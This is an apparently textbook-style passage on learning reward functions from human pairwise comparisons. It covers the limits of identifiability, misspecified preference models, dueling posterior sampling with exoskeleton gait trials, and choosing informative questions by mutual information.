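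| Probability distributions over whole trajectories, without noise | Potential shaping, scale and rewards of unreachable transitions |

The first row is so favourable because fragments can have any length, including zero. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment gives log-odds of $R(s,a,s')/c$, which also fixes the constant. In practice, this would mean asking a person whether one step is better than nothing.

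*Potential shaping* means choosing a number $\phi(s)$ for every state and changing the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

The terms added along a trajectory cancel in sequence, leaving only $-\phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\phi$ has the same value at all starting states, every trajectory changes by the same amount, which does not affect any comparison. Adding a constant $k$ to every reward is the special case $\phi = -k/(1-\gamma)$. But the definition requires $\phi$ to be zero wherever a run ends, which rules out this case in tasks that can end, consistent with the grid-world example.

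By an earlier theorem, potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. Positive scaling doesn't either, and the rewards of unreachable transitions don't matter as long as those transitions stay unreachable. So if an agent stays in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity that noisy comparisons leave in the reward doesn't affect which policies are optimal, but the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons can, as in the gamble.

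Unreachable transitions become a problem when the dynamics change. If the robot can never slip from the grass into a ditch in its simulator, the person's answers give no information about how bad slipping would be. On real, wet grass it can slip, and the learned reward for slipping is then whatever the prior assigned. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for data that determine only the average reward over the possible next states, as many kinds of demonstration do. With such data, the average learned reward of an action could be any number wherever the dynamics have changed. Trajectory comparisons are better in principle because the person sees which next state occurred.

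Comparisons can also fail to determine the discount factor. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of single steps contain no information about it, since there is no later reward to discount. Language model training usually treats a whole response as one step, so the designer has to choose the discount factor for any longer task.

### How the prior fills the gaps

The agent keeps its prior along an invisible direction. Suppose a robot receives a reward of $-1$ for each stretch of gravel and $-2$ for each stretch of grass, and the person compares only paths of equal length. The robot learns that gravel is better by 1 but learns nothing about the average of the two rewards. With a standard normal prior on each reward, the posterior mean approaches $+0.5$ for gravel and $-0.5$ for grass. These values rank paths of equal length correctly, but on a task that ends when the robot reaches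 a destination, they favor driving back and forth on gravel forever. Drawing rewards from the posterior instead of using the mean does not solve this, because 76% of the draws give gravel a positive reward, however many comparisons the person has made.

Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If every gravel path in the data was lit and every grass path was dark, the agent can't tell whether the person likes gravel or light. A symmetric prior divides the credit equally, so the estimated rewards for gravel, grass and light are $\tfrac13$, $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$. For a dark gravel path against a lit grass path, the agent then predicts an advantage of $\tfrac13$ for gravel, with a standard deviation of 1.63. An agent that looks only at the mean will always take the dark gravel. Under the full posterior, the probability that this choice is right is only 58%, so such a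 pair is worth asking about.

Other priors give different results where the comparisons don't determine the reward. A designer who knows that every step should carry a penalty can give the rewards a negative prior mean, which makes endless driving less attractive. With a Gaussian process prior, the posterior can narrow even in directions that were never tested by a comparison, but this extra confidence is justified only to the extent that the kernel captures which inputs have similar rewards.

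### A linear model of logistic answers

So far the agent's model of the person has been correct. Novoseller and colleagues also tested their linear regression on simulated people who answered according to the logistic link. There the regression estimates the average label, $p(u) - \tfrac12$, instead of $u$. This does little harm for a single pair, because the larger utility still gets the larger estimate, but the errors do not add up consistently across pairs.

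Suppose that every path has two stretches and that, at temperature 1, a stretch of gravel is worth 6 more than a stretch of mud, and a stretch of grass 2 more. The person compares each of gravel–mud and grass–mud with mud–mud many times, choosing gravel–mud 99.8% of the time and grass–mud 88% of the time. The regression estimates an advantage over mud of 0.498 for gravel and 0.381 for grass. Its estimate for two stretches of grass is therefore 0.762, more than for one stretch of gravel, although the true advantages are 4 for the two stretches of grass and 6 for the gravel. The person would choose gravel–mud over grass–grass 88% of the time, but the regression predicts 24%. Further answers about the two original pairs make the agent more certain of the wrong ranking.

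If the agent asks about all three pairs equally often, the estimates become 0.605 and 0.166 and the ranking is correct. With a wrong link, unlike a correct one, the outcome therefore depends on which pairs the agent asked about, even with unlimited data.

The regression still performed well in the simulations with logistic noise, so a wrong link does not necessarily ruin the policy. The risk is greatest when some of the compared utility differences are several times the temperature, where the logistic curve flattens. The link itself can also be estimated. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes alternating between fitting the utilities with the link held fixed and fitting the link with the utilities held fixed, requiring only that the link be monotone.

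### Wrong temperatures and pooled raters

A wrong temperature is harmless if the agent has plenty of data and is free to rescale the rewards, since the estimates are only off by a constant factor. It matters when the prior fixes the scale. Suppose the agent knows that one of two paths is better by exactly 1 and starts with even odds on which it is. If path A wins six comparisons out of ten, its lead of two wins multiplies the odds that it is better by $e^{2/c}$, where $c$ is the temperature. At the true temperature of 2, the probability that A is better is 73%. An agent that assumes a more careful rater, with $c = 0.5$, gets 98% from the same answers.

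Rescaling also fails when raters with different temperatures judge different pairs. Suppose a careful rater ($c = 0.5$) compares gravel with mud, where the true difference is 1, and a careless rater ($c = 2$) compares grass with mud, where the true difference is 1.5. The log-odds are 2 and 0.75, so a model with a single temperature would rank gravel well above grass, even though grass is better.

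Raters can also disagree about what they value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that an agent cannot identify the mix of rater types from pairwise choices and needs rankings of at least three options. Two equal groups with opposite tastes, like the gravel and grass raters earlier, split evenly on every pair, and so do raters who answer at random. Full rankings of three options would distinguish the two cases, because the opposed groups would produce only two of the six possible orders.

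Pooled preferences can be cyclic even when each rater's preferences are consistent. If a third of the raters rank three options A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A logistic model fitted with equal weight on each pair gives all three options the same utility, so it predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

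### People who judge decisions instead of rewards

All these models assume that people judge a segment of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues question this with an example of two driving segments. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

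The proposed alternative is that people judge how far the actions fell short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most utility the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most it can expect after first taking action $a$. The *regret* of a segment is then

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\,\big],$$

and the person's choice follows the logistic link applied to the difference in regret. This is a property of one segment, unlike the cumulative regret that measures a learning agent's losses. A segment of optimal actions has zero regret even if bad luck follows. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind always determine the set of optimal policies, even if the answers are noiseless, the discount factor is unknown or runs vary in length.

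To test the idea on people, the researchers built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each step loses 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks change this by 1. Participants recruited online learned the rules by playing, with rewards expressed in dollars. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting the sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

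Prediction error here is the average negative log-probability of held-out answers, with a scale factor fitted for each model. Guessing gives an error of 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model is clearly better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the agent's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

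The researchers then learned rewards from subsets of the data. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The summed-reward model did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it did worse than random actions. All the human data come from one game with no randomness, and the participants had learned its rewards in advance, so the size of the regret model's advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

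If people judge by regret, the summed-reward model can still fit their answers perfectly by learning $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ as its "reward". This is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so maximising it gives optimal behaviour in the same environment, which may explain why the wrong model can succeed. But equal-length comparisons cannot determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, and a small positive constant could again make an agent prefer never to finish. The learned values also depend on where each action led during training, so they can be wrong if the dynamics change.

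### How a posterior narrows around the wrong reward

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what a logistic model learns when no reward function fits the true choice probabilities. Apart from a constant, the quantity that the fit minimises is proportional to

$$K(r) = \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{\text{pair}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_r\big),$$

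where $w_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of the comparisons that involve that pair. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly the model's probability $p_r$ predicts answers that really follow $p_{\text{true}}$. With unlimited data, the fit ends up at the reward function $\hat r$ with the smallest weighted error.

The posterior also concentrates around $\hat r$. After $n$ answers, the log of the ratio between the posterior densities at $\hat r$ and at another reward function $r$ is roughly $n\,[K(r) - K(\hat r)]$, which grows with $n$. This expression depends only on the difference between the two errors, so the posterior narrows even if $\hat r$ itself fits badly and $K(\hat r)$ is large. The posterior's width measures uncertainty among the reward functions in the model, not whether any of them is right.

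Even the best fit can get the direction of a preference wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with two groups of two responses. Averaged over the pairs with one response from each group, the log-odds favour the first group by about 0.32, mostly because one of its responses wins one comparison 98% of the time. Yet the fitted rewards average about 0.07 lower for that group, because the same rewards must also fit the other pairs. The example is artificial and shows only that such a reversal is possible. It is less clear how often small modelling errors cause large reward errors in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pose the same question for learning from demonstrations and cite an experiment in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

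A good fit doesn't prove that the model is correct either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the logistic model fits exactly whenever a dataset's winning and losing responses come independently from two fixed sources for each prompt. For example, if a developer pairs answers from a strong language model with answers from a weak one and labels the strong model's answers as winners, the logistic model fits perfectly even though the labels don't record anyone's preferences. The learned reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one.

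Testing the model on held-out comparisons can expose a wrong link if they include new kinds of pairs. In the mud example, the regression reproduces the answers to both original questions exactly, so asking them again would not reveal the error. A few dozen comparisons of gravel–mud with grass–grass would be enough to show that the regression is wrong.

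## Acting on a sampled reward: dueling posterior sampling

The agent uses its posterior over reward functions to decide which trajectories to run. In *posterior sampling*, it draws one reward function at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. This makes use of the agent's uncertainty, which acting only on the posterior mean would ignore. An option that is probably not the best, but might be, ranks first in some draws, so the agent tries it occasionally. Such draws become rare as the posterior narrows. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, so researchers also call it Thompson sampling. Novoseller and colleagues adapted it to comparisons of trajectories and named the result *dueling posterior sampling* (DPS).

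### One round of the algorithm

The agent starts each round with a posterior over the reward vector $r$ and another over the transition dynamics, which it also has to learn. It then takes these steps:

1. Draw transition probabilities $\tilde p$ from the dynamics posterior and a reward vector $\tilde r$ from the reward posterior.
2. Compute the policy that would be optimal if $\tilde p$ and $\tilde r$ were correct.
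3. Repeat both steps with new, independent draws to get a second policy.
4. Run each policy once and ask the person which trajectory was better.
5. Update the dynamics posterior with every transition in the two trajectories, and the reward posterior with the answer.

The dynamics are easier to learn, because the agent sees which state follows each action. For each state and action, the agent must estimate the probability of each possible next state. The prior over these probabilities is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter per next state. Each observed transition adds 1 to the parameter for the state reached. Suppose there are three possible next states with a parameter of 1 each, and the agent has reached them 8, 2 and 0 times. The parameters become 9, 3 and 1, so the expected probabilities are 69%, 23% and 8%. A single draw from the posterior will differ from these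 values, but by less as the counts grow.

Step 2 uses *value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the trajectory. Let $V_t(s)$ be the most utility the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards if it is in state $s$ and the draws are correct. After the last step, $h$, there is nothing left to earn, so $V_{h+1}(s) = 0$. For $t = h, h-1, \dots, 1$, the agent computes

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, \tilde r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big],$$

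and the policy takes whichever action gives the maximum. RiverSwim has six states, two actions and 50 steps, which allows $2^{300}$ different policies of this kind. Value iteration finds the best one by evaluating the expression in brackets only 600 times.

If the draws come from the exact posterior, the agent chooses each policy with the probability that it is optimal, given the data so far. The agent keeps the same draw for a whole trajectory, so when the draw assigns a high reward to a distant state, the agent follows a consistent plan to get there. Occasional random actions would rarely take it that far.

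### Why the agent draws twice

DPS combines two earlier algorithms. One is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which Osband, Russo and Van Roy published in 2013. Like DPS, it samples dynamics and rewards and solves the sampled problem by value iteration, but it runs only one policy per round because it observes a numerical reward at every step. An agent that learns from comparisons needs at least two trajectories to learn anything about the reward.

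With two independent draws from the same posterior, both policies improve as the agent learns. If the agent instead compared each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, it would have to run that policy in every round, and would keep losing reward if the policy were poor.

This idea comes from Self-Sparring, an algorithm for dueling bandits that Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*. Its predecessor, Sparring, which Ailon and colleagues proposed, trains two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. Each picks an option, and the algorithm whose option wins scores 1 while the other scores 0. Neither accounts for the other's choice, so a loss to the best option counts the same as a loss to the worst. Self-Sparring instead keeps a single posterior and samples from it to choose all the options being compared.

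The simplest version of Self-Sparring treats the options as unrelated. For each option with $W$ wins and $F$ losses, the agent draws a number from $\text{Beta}(W+1, F+1)$, the posterior for the bias of a coin after $W$ heads and $F$ tails. The option with the highest number becomes the first contestant. The agent then draws again for every option to choose the second. At first, an option's win rate depends heavily on which opponents it faced. As the agent settles on the best option, that option becomes the usual opponent, and every other option's win rate approaches its probability of beating the best one, which is below one half.

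Sui and colleagues proved that the agent converges to the best option under a condition they call *approximate linearity*. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's margin over C must exceed B's margin over C by at least a fixed fraction of A's margin over B. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say this condition generalises Ailon's linear link. The logistic and probit links also satisfy it if utilities are bounded. A second version of Self-Sparring uses a Gaussian process, so a result for one option also changes the estimates for similar options.

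DPS keeps the two draws but replaces the win counts with a posterior over rewards, since no agent could keep separate records for $2^{300}$ policies. Novoseller compared DPS with Sparring in a simpler setting without states, where the agent chose among 1,000 options described by 3, 5 or 10 features and made 500 comparisons per run. The two Sparring learners used *upper confidence bounds*, each picking the option with the highest plausible payoff. Novoseller tuned them separately for each combination of feature count and noise model, but kept each version of DPS at fixed settings. DPS still compared favourably, possibly because it takes account of both options when it learns from a comparison.

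### How exploration fades

In the example of the gravel and grass paths there are no dynamics to learn, so each draw of the rewards simply selects a path. Take the linear regression posterior with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. After $n$ unanimous wins for gravel, the utility difference has mean $n/(1+2n)$ and variance $2/(1+2n)$, so the probability that a draw ranks grass first is

$$q_n = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{n}{\sqrt{2(1+2n)}}\right).$$

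The two draws disagree if exactly one of them ranks grass first, which has probability $2q_n(1-q_n)$.

| Wins for gravel | Probability that a draw ranks grass first | Probability that the two draws disagree | Average rounds until they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 12% | 8.7 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 3% | 37 |

If the person picked gravel by mistake in the first comparison, the robot will compare the two paths again about two rounds later, on average. After gravel has won ten times, the robot takes it both times in 88% of rounds.

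When the draws agree, the robot takes the same path twice and the person has to choose between identical trajectories. The feature difference is zero, so the reward posterior does not change. Only rounds with a disagreement can add a win, and collecting ten wins therefore takes about 42 rounds on average. (The simple version of Self-Sparring would record one win and one loss for gravel, which moves its win rate towards one half.)

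In these rounds, the robot still takes the path it estimates to be better, but the question wastes the person's time. After ten wins, the person answers seven or eight pointless questions for every useful one, unless the designer has the robot skip the question when the two trajectories match.

In an environment with random transitions, the agent can learn even when it runs the same policy twice. If the robot slips off the gravel on one run but not on the other, the feature counts differ, and the person's answer is evidence about how bad slipping is. Both runs also add to the counts in the dynamics posterior, whatever the answer.

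The width of the distribution strongly affects how fast exploration fades. After the same ten wins, grass had only a 1 in 2,048 probability of being better under the linear link's exact posterior, so two draws from it would disagree about once in a thousand rounds. With the inflation factor of about 4 from the proofs, they would still disagree about 45% of the time. If the two paths were equally good, the answers would split roughly evenly and the draws would disagree in nearly half the rounds, however much data the robot had. The robot would therefore keep asking questions indefinitely, although this would add no regret.

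### The simulated tasks

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS on three tasks. In RiverSwim, the best policy always heads for a distant goal, but heading the other way quickly yields a small reward, and the agent can get stuck there. The second task was a set of randomly generated decision problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, in which most actions lead to only a few states and large rewards are rare. The third was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine started each episode in a random state.

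Mountain Car needed a different prior on the dynamics. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1 for each of its 100 states, an agent that had seen an action lead to the same state ten times out of ten would still give that outcome a probability of only 10%. With 0.0005, the value the researchers chose after tuning, the probability would be 99.5%.

For each task, the researchers simulated five kinds of person, four with logistic noise at different temperatures and one with linear noise. They combined DPS with three reward posteriors: linear regression, Gaussian process regression, and Chu and Ghahramani's preference model, adapted to trajectories with a logistic link. They used posterior sampling with the true numerical rewards as an upper bound, and an earlier preference-based algorithm, Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), as a baseline. They ran every algorithm 100 times in each condition.

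DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with the algorithm that was given the true rewards. All three reward posteriors worked well. But EPMC was a weak baseline. It explores by taking random actions with a fixed probability, which keeps lowering its score even after it has learned a good policy. It also assumes that both trajectories start in the same state, and in Mountain Car the starting states were random. The tuning favored EPMC, though, because the researchers tuned it separately for each noise level and tuned DPS only on nearly noiseless answers.

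More noise usually made DPS worse. In RiverSwim, however, most of the reward posteriors did best at temperature 1, the second-lowest noise level, rather than at 0.001, the lowest. The researchers' explanation is that the least noisy answers make it harder to escape from the small reward. A calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose a run that collects the small reward earns 0.25 more than one that earns nothing. At temperature 0.001 the person always prefers it, so the agent soon becomes confident that it should stay near the small reward. At temperature 1 the person prefers it only 56% of the time, so the agent remains uncertain and keeps exploring. If a run to the distant goal earns 5 more, the person prefers it 99% of the time even at temperature 1. Moderate noise can therefore obscure the preference for the small reward while the preference for the distant goal stays clear. This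 depends on a large gap between the two rewards, so it isn't a general reason to prefer noisier answers.

The tuned settings are further evidence that the width of the distribution controls exploration. The agent multiplies the covariance of the preference model's Laplace approximation by a factor $\alpha$ before sampling from it. The best value was 1 in RiverSwim but 0.01 in the other two tasks, which makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. One possible reason is that the model used a temperature of 1, while the answers used for tuning had a temperature of 0.001 and were therefore much more reliable than the model predicts.

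The researchers chose such settings by running each candidate 30 times and measuring the true reward. Nobody could do this with a real person, because the person's reward is hidden and their patience is limited. Performance was fairly stable across the settings they tried, so a rough guess may be good enough.

The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of posterior sampling. EPMC differs from DPS in how it assigns credit and in how it explores, so either difference could explain its poor results. A more direct test would give a second agent the same reward posterior and have it act on the mean. The simulated people were also simple, judging every trajectory by its total reward and never changing their minds. The participants in Knox and colleagues' delivery game gave answers that fitted a regret model better than a total-reward model. The largest task had 300 unknown rewards, few enough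 for the agent to list every state and solve each sampled problem exactly.

### Exoskeleton trials with people

Members of the same group have tested a relative of DPS on people. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) wanted to find the most comfortable gait for people wearing Atalante, a motorised lower-body exoskeleton. Comfort has no obvious numerical measure to optimise. The researchers measured how much energy the participants used, but could not infer their preferences from it because the exoskeleton powers the walking.

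Their algorithm, CoSpar, combines Self-Sparring with the Gaussian process preference model and a probit link. It treats a gait as a single option, so it doesn't need to learn dynamics or assign credit. CoSpar can draw two gaits per round, as DPS does with policies, but in the trials it drew one, and the wearer compared it with the previous gait. This gives nearly twice as many comparisons for the same amount of walking. In simulations with 150 trials, it gave 149 comparisons, while drawing separate pairs gave 75 and the slowest learning.

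The wearer can also suggest an improvement, such as a slightly longer step, and CoSpar records the suggested gait as preferred to the one just tried. Such suggestions improved the results in every simulated setting.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then walked with the step lengths that the model predicted would have the highest, an average and the lowest utility, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's. The probability of this by chance is 1 in 216, but the test was easy because the predicted utilities were far apart. One participant also tested two parameters at once, first step length with step duration and then step length with step width, and the rankings again matched the model's.

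CoSpar computes a joint posterior over every available gait, which becomes impossible with many parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters would give a million gaits and a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. LineCoSpar, which Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, considers only a small part of the space at a time. In each round it picks a random line through the gait with the highest estimated utility. It then draws utilities for points on that line and for the gaits already in the data, and the wearer tries the gait with the highest draw. LineCoSpar also replaces the probit link with the logistic, which worked better.

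Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits, which varied in six parameters, including step dimensions and pelvis tilt. Without telling the volunteers that a test phase had begun, the researchers then had each person compare their predicted best gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the predicted gait all four times, one preferred it three times and one only once, for a total of 20 out of 24. The predicted gaits differed considerably between people, with step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres.

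A gait can beat random ones without being close to the best. The study also had no control group using another way of choosing gaits, and each participant could give up to 30 suggestions in addition to 29 comparisons. The results therefore show that the whole system usually found a gait people liked, but not how much posterior sampling contributed. None of the participants had paraplegia, and Tucker and colleagues expect people who do to have different preferences. They also note that a wearer's preferences may change over time, which the model does not allow for.

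## Choosing the most informative comparison

Dueling posterior sampling picks policies that might be optimal and asks the person to compare the resulting trajectories. When trajectories are easy to generate, for example in a simulator, the agent can instead generate thousands of pairs and choose which one to show. The agent then explores by choosing questions, so it needs a way to score a question before it knows the answer.

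### Mutual information

One natural score is how much the answer should narrow the posterior. The usual measure of spread is *entropy*. For an answer with two possible values, one of which has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. The *mutual information* between the reward $r$ and the answer $y$ is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over $r$. That entropy is hard to compute when there are many unknown rewards. But mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the *answer* if the agent learned the reward. With $M$ samples from the posterior, where sample $m$ predicts that the person will choose trajectory 2 with probability $p_m$,

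$$\mathrm{MI} \approx h\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_m\right) - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M h(p_m).$$

The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, measures how unsure the agent is about the answer. The second, the average entropy of the individual predictions, measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew the reward, because people's answers are noisy. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

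Suppose only two reward vectors are possible and they are equally likely. One makes gravel better than grass by 2.2, and the other makes it worse by 2.2. Under the logistic link at temperature 1, the person chooses gravel with probability 0.9 under the first reward vector and 0.1 under the second. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the robot shows the same path twice, both reward vectors give a probability of 0.5. The answer still has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$.

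When the posterior is narrow, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{I(u)\; x^\top \Sigma\, x}{2\ln 2},$$

where $I(u)$ is the Fisher information of the answer and $x^\top\Sigma\,x$ is the posterior variance of the utility difference. A useful question therefore needs both a link that is still steep at this difference and an agent that doesn't yet know the difference.

*D-optimal design*, a method from statistics, gives the same ranking. It picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of the precision matrix. Adding a comparison to the Laplace precision matrix $G$ multiplies its determinant by $1 + I(u)\,x^\top G^{-1}x$, which contains the same product. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) includes this rule among several for choosing the data that train the last, linear layer of a language model's reward model. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement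 Learning* (2025) applies it in batches. The agent collects many trajectory pairs before asking for any preferences, then asks only about the most informative pairs, so that people can answer in parallel.

### Where the criteria disagree

An older criterion in robotics is *volume removal*, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) to choose questions about simulated driving. In a Bayesian update, the total weight on the reward vectors drops by one minus the average probability of the observed answer, before the agent rescales the weights to add up to one. Volume removal maximises the expected drop, which for a pair is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Christiano and colleagues used another simple score, the variance of the $p_m$, with several reward models in place of posterior samples.

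The table scores four questions when two reward vectors are equally likely.

| Predictions under the two rewards | Volume removal | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 and 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.160 |

Volume removal depends only on the average prediction, so it can't distinguish the worthless first question from the excellent last one. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that showing two identical trajectories always achieves the highest possible score. They think the method works in practice only because the optimiser tends to stop at a different, locally optimal question. In one of their examples, a robot must learn how fast a person wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at the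 start. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which would split the possibilities in half if anyone could tell the two speeds apart. The method goes wrong because it ignores noise in people's answers. If people never made mistakes, the second term of the mutual information would be zero for every pair without a tie, and the two criteria would rank those pairs identically.

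Ranking by variance avoids the identical pair but reverses the order of the two middle questions. Mutual information is approximately the variance divided by a measure of the noise in the answer, $\mathrm{MI} \approx \mathrm{Var}(p)/[2\ln 2\;\bar p(1-\bar p)]$, and this noise is small when the answer is nearly certain. In the third question, the person will probably make the expected choice, but if they don't, the odds shift 35 to 1 towards the second reward vector. That calculation assumes the model is right about rare mistakes. If 10% of answers are random, the scores of the two middle questions become 0.10 and 0.11 bits, and most of the difference disappears.

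### Testing easier questions on people

Because mutual information subtracts the person's uncertainty, it favours questions that the person can answer confidently whichever reward is true. Bıyık and colleagues compared it with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and a robot that hits a falling capsule into baskets. They generated 500,000 random pairs per task and picked the best-scoring pair for each question. Over 100 randomly drawn reward vectors, learning was faster with mutual information on every task. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, though only slightly fewer than random questions.

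The researchers then recruited 15 people for two of the simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants rated the mutual information questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also saw the trajectory each method had learned and preferred the one from mutual information. The study had no group that answered random questions, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from mutual information's good questions and how much from volume removal's bad ones.

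Both methods are *greedy*, choosing each question as if it were the last, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues state that greedy selection with three times as many questions obtains at least 95% of the information in the best sequence. The theorem they cite is about sets chosen in advance, so it is less clear how far this guarantee covers questions that depend on earlier answers. In their stopping rule, the designer sets a minimum information gain, in bits, for each question, and the agent stops when no remaining question meets its minimum.

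### Active learning with a Gaussian process reward

These experiments assumed a reward that is linear in a few features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced it with a Gaussian process, using a probit link and the Laplace approximation. Let $\mu$ and $v$ be the posterior mean and variance of the utility difference between two trajectories, and $s^2$ the variance of the noise in the person's comparison. The mutual information is then approximately

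$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+v}}\right)\right) - \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2\; s^2}{\pi\ln 2\; s^2+2v}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{\pi\ln 2\; s^2+2v}\right).$$

The second term approximates $h(\Phi(z))$ by the bell curve $e^{-z^2/(\pi\ln 2)}$, whose average under a Gaussian has a simple formula, so the agent can score a pair without drawing samples. In the paper, this term has half the noise variance of the first, which would give some pairs a positive score even when $v = 0$ and there is nothing to learn. The version here uses the same noise variance in both. With $\mu = 1$ and $s^2 = 1$, a question scores 0.44 bits if $v = 3$ and 0.08 bits if $v = 0.3$.

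In simulations of the driving and capsule tasks, with up to 200 questions, the Gaussian process predicted preferences better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process learned more slowly but caught up. Choosing questions by mutual information worked better than choosing them at random, though how much better depended on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull, such as a car creeping back and forth, so the researchers selected a diverse test set. They warn that with too many test trajectories, random questions can appear as good or better, because dull behaviour dominates both the training and the test data.

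In the human study, a Fetch robot learned a kind of mini-golf from ten people. Each person privately scored eight targets from 2 to 9, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. It learned three reward models, each from 15 comparisons. Another five comparisons per person, chosen at random, tested the models' predictions, and each person rated the robot's final shots from 1 to 9.

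| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

The first two rows differ only in how the robot chose its questions, so they are fairly direct evidence that the choice matters, though from few people. In the last row, the reward is linear in speed and angle, so it is always highest at the edge of the robot's range and can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Even with the most informative questions for that model, the robot made worse shots than it did with random questions and a flexible model. The flexible model also has limits, since the computation becomes heavy with many features and a designer still has to choose them.

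### Features that earlier data left open

Sometimes no available pair would help, as when every gravel path in the robot's environment is lit and every grass path is dark. *CRED* (2026) lets the agent choose the environment as well as the trajectories. An outer search looks for an environment whose best question is as informative as possible, which here would mean finding or simulating a dark gravel path.

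A harder problem arises when the posterior is confident and wrong, because maximizing mutual information then favors questions about other things. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem in robots that start from human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. Under a standard posterior, that neglect counts as evidence that distance to people doesn't matter, and the robot uses its first questions to correct the mistake.

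The method sorts features into three groups (well-taught, neglected and irrelevant) using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of what is relevant to the task. It then builds a Gaussian prior for the comparisons. The prior keeps the mean and precision from the demonstrations for well-taught features, is flat (zero precision) for neglected features, and is concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. The method still chooses questions by mutual information, but most of the uncertainty now lies in the neglected features, so it asks about those.

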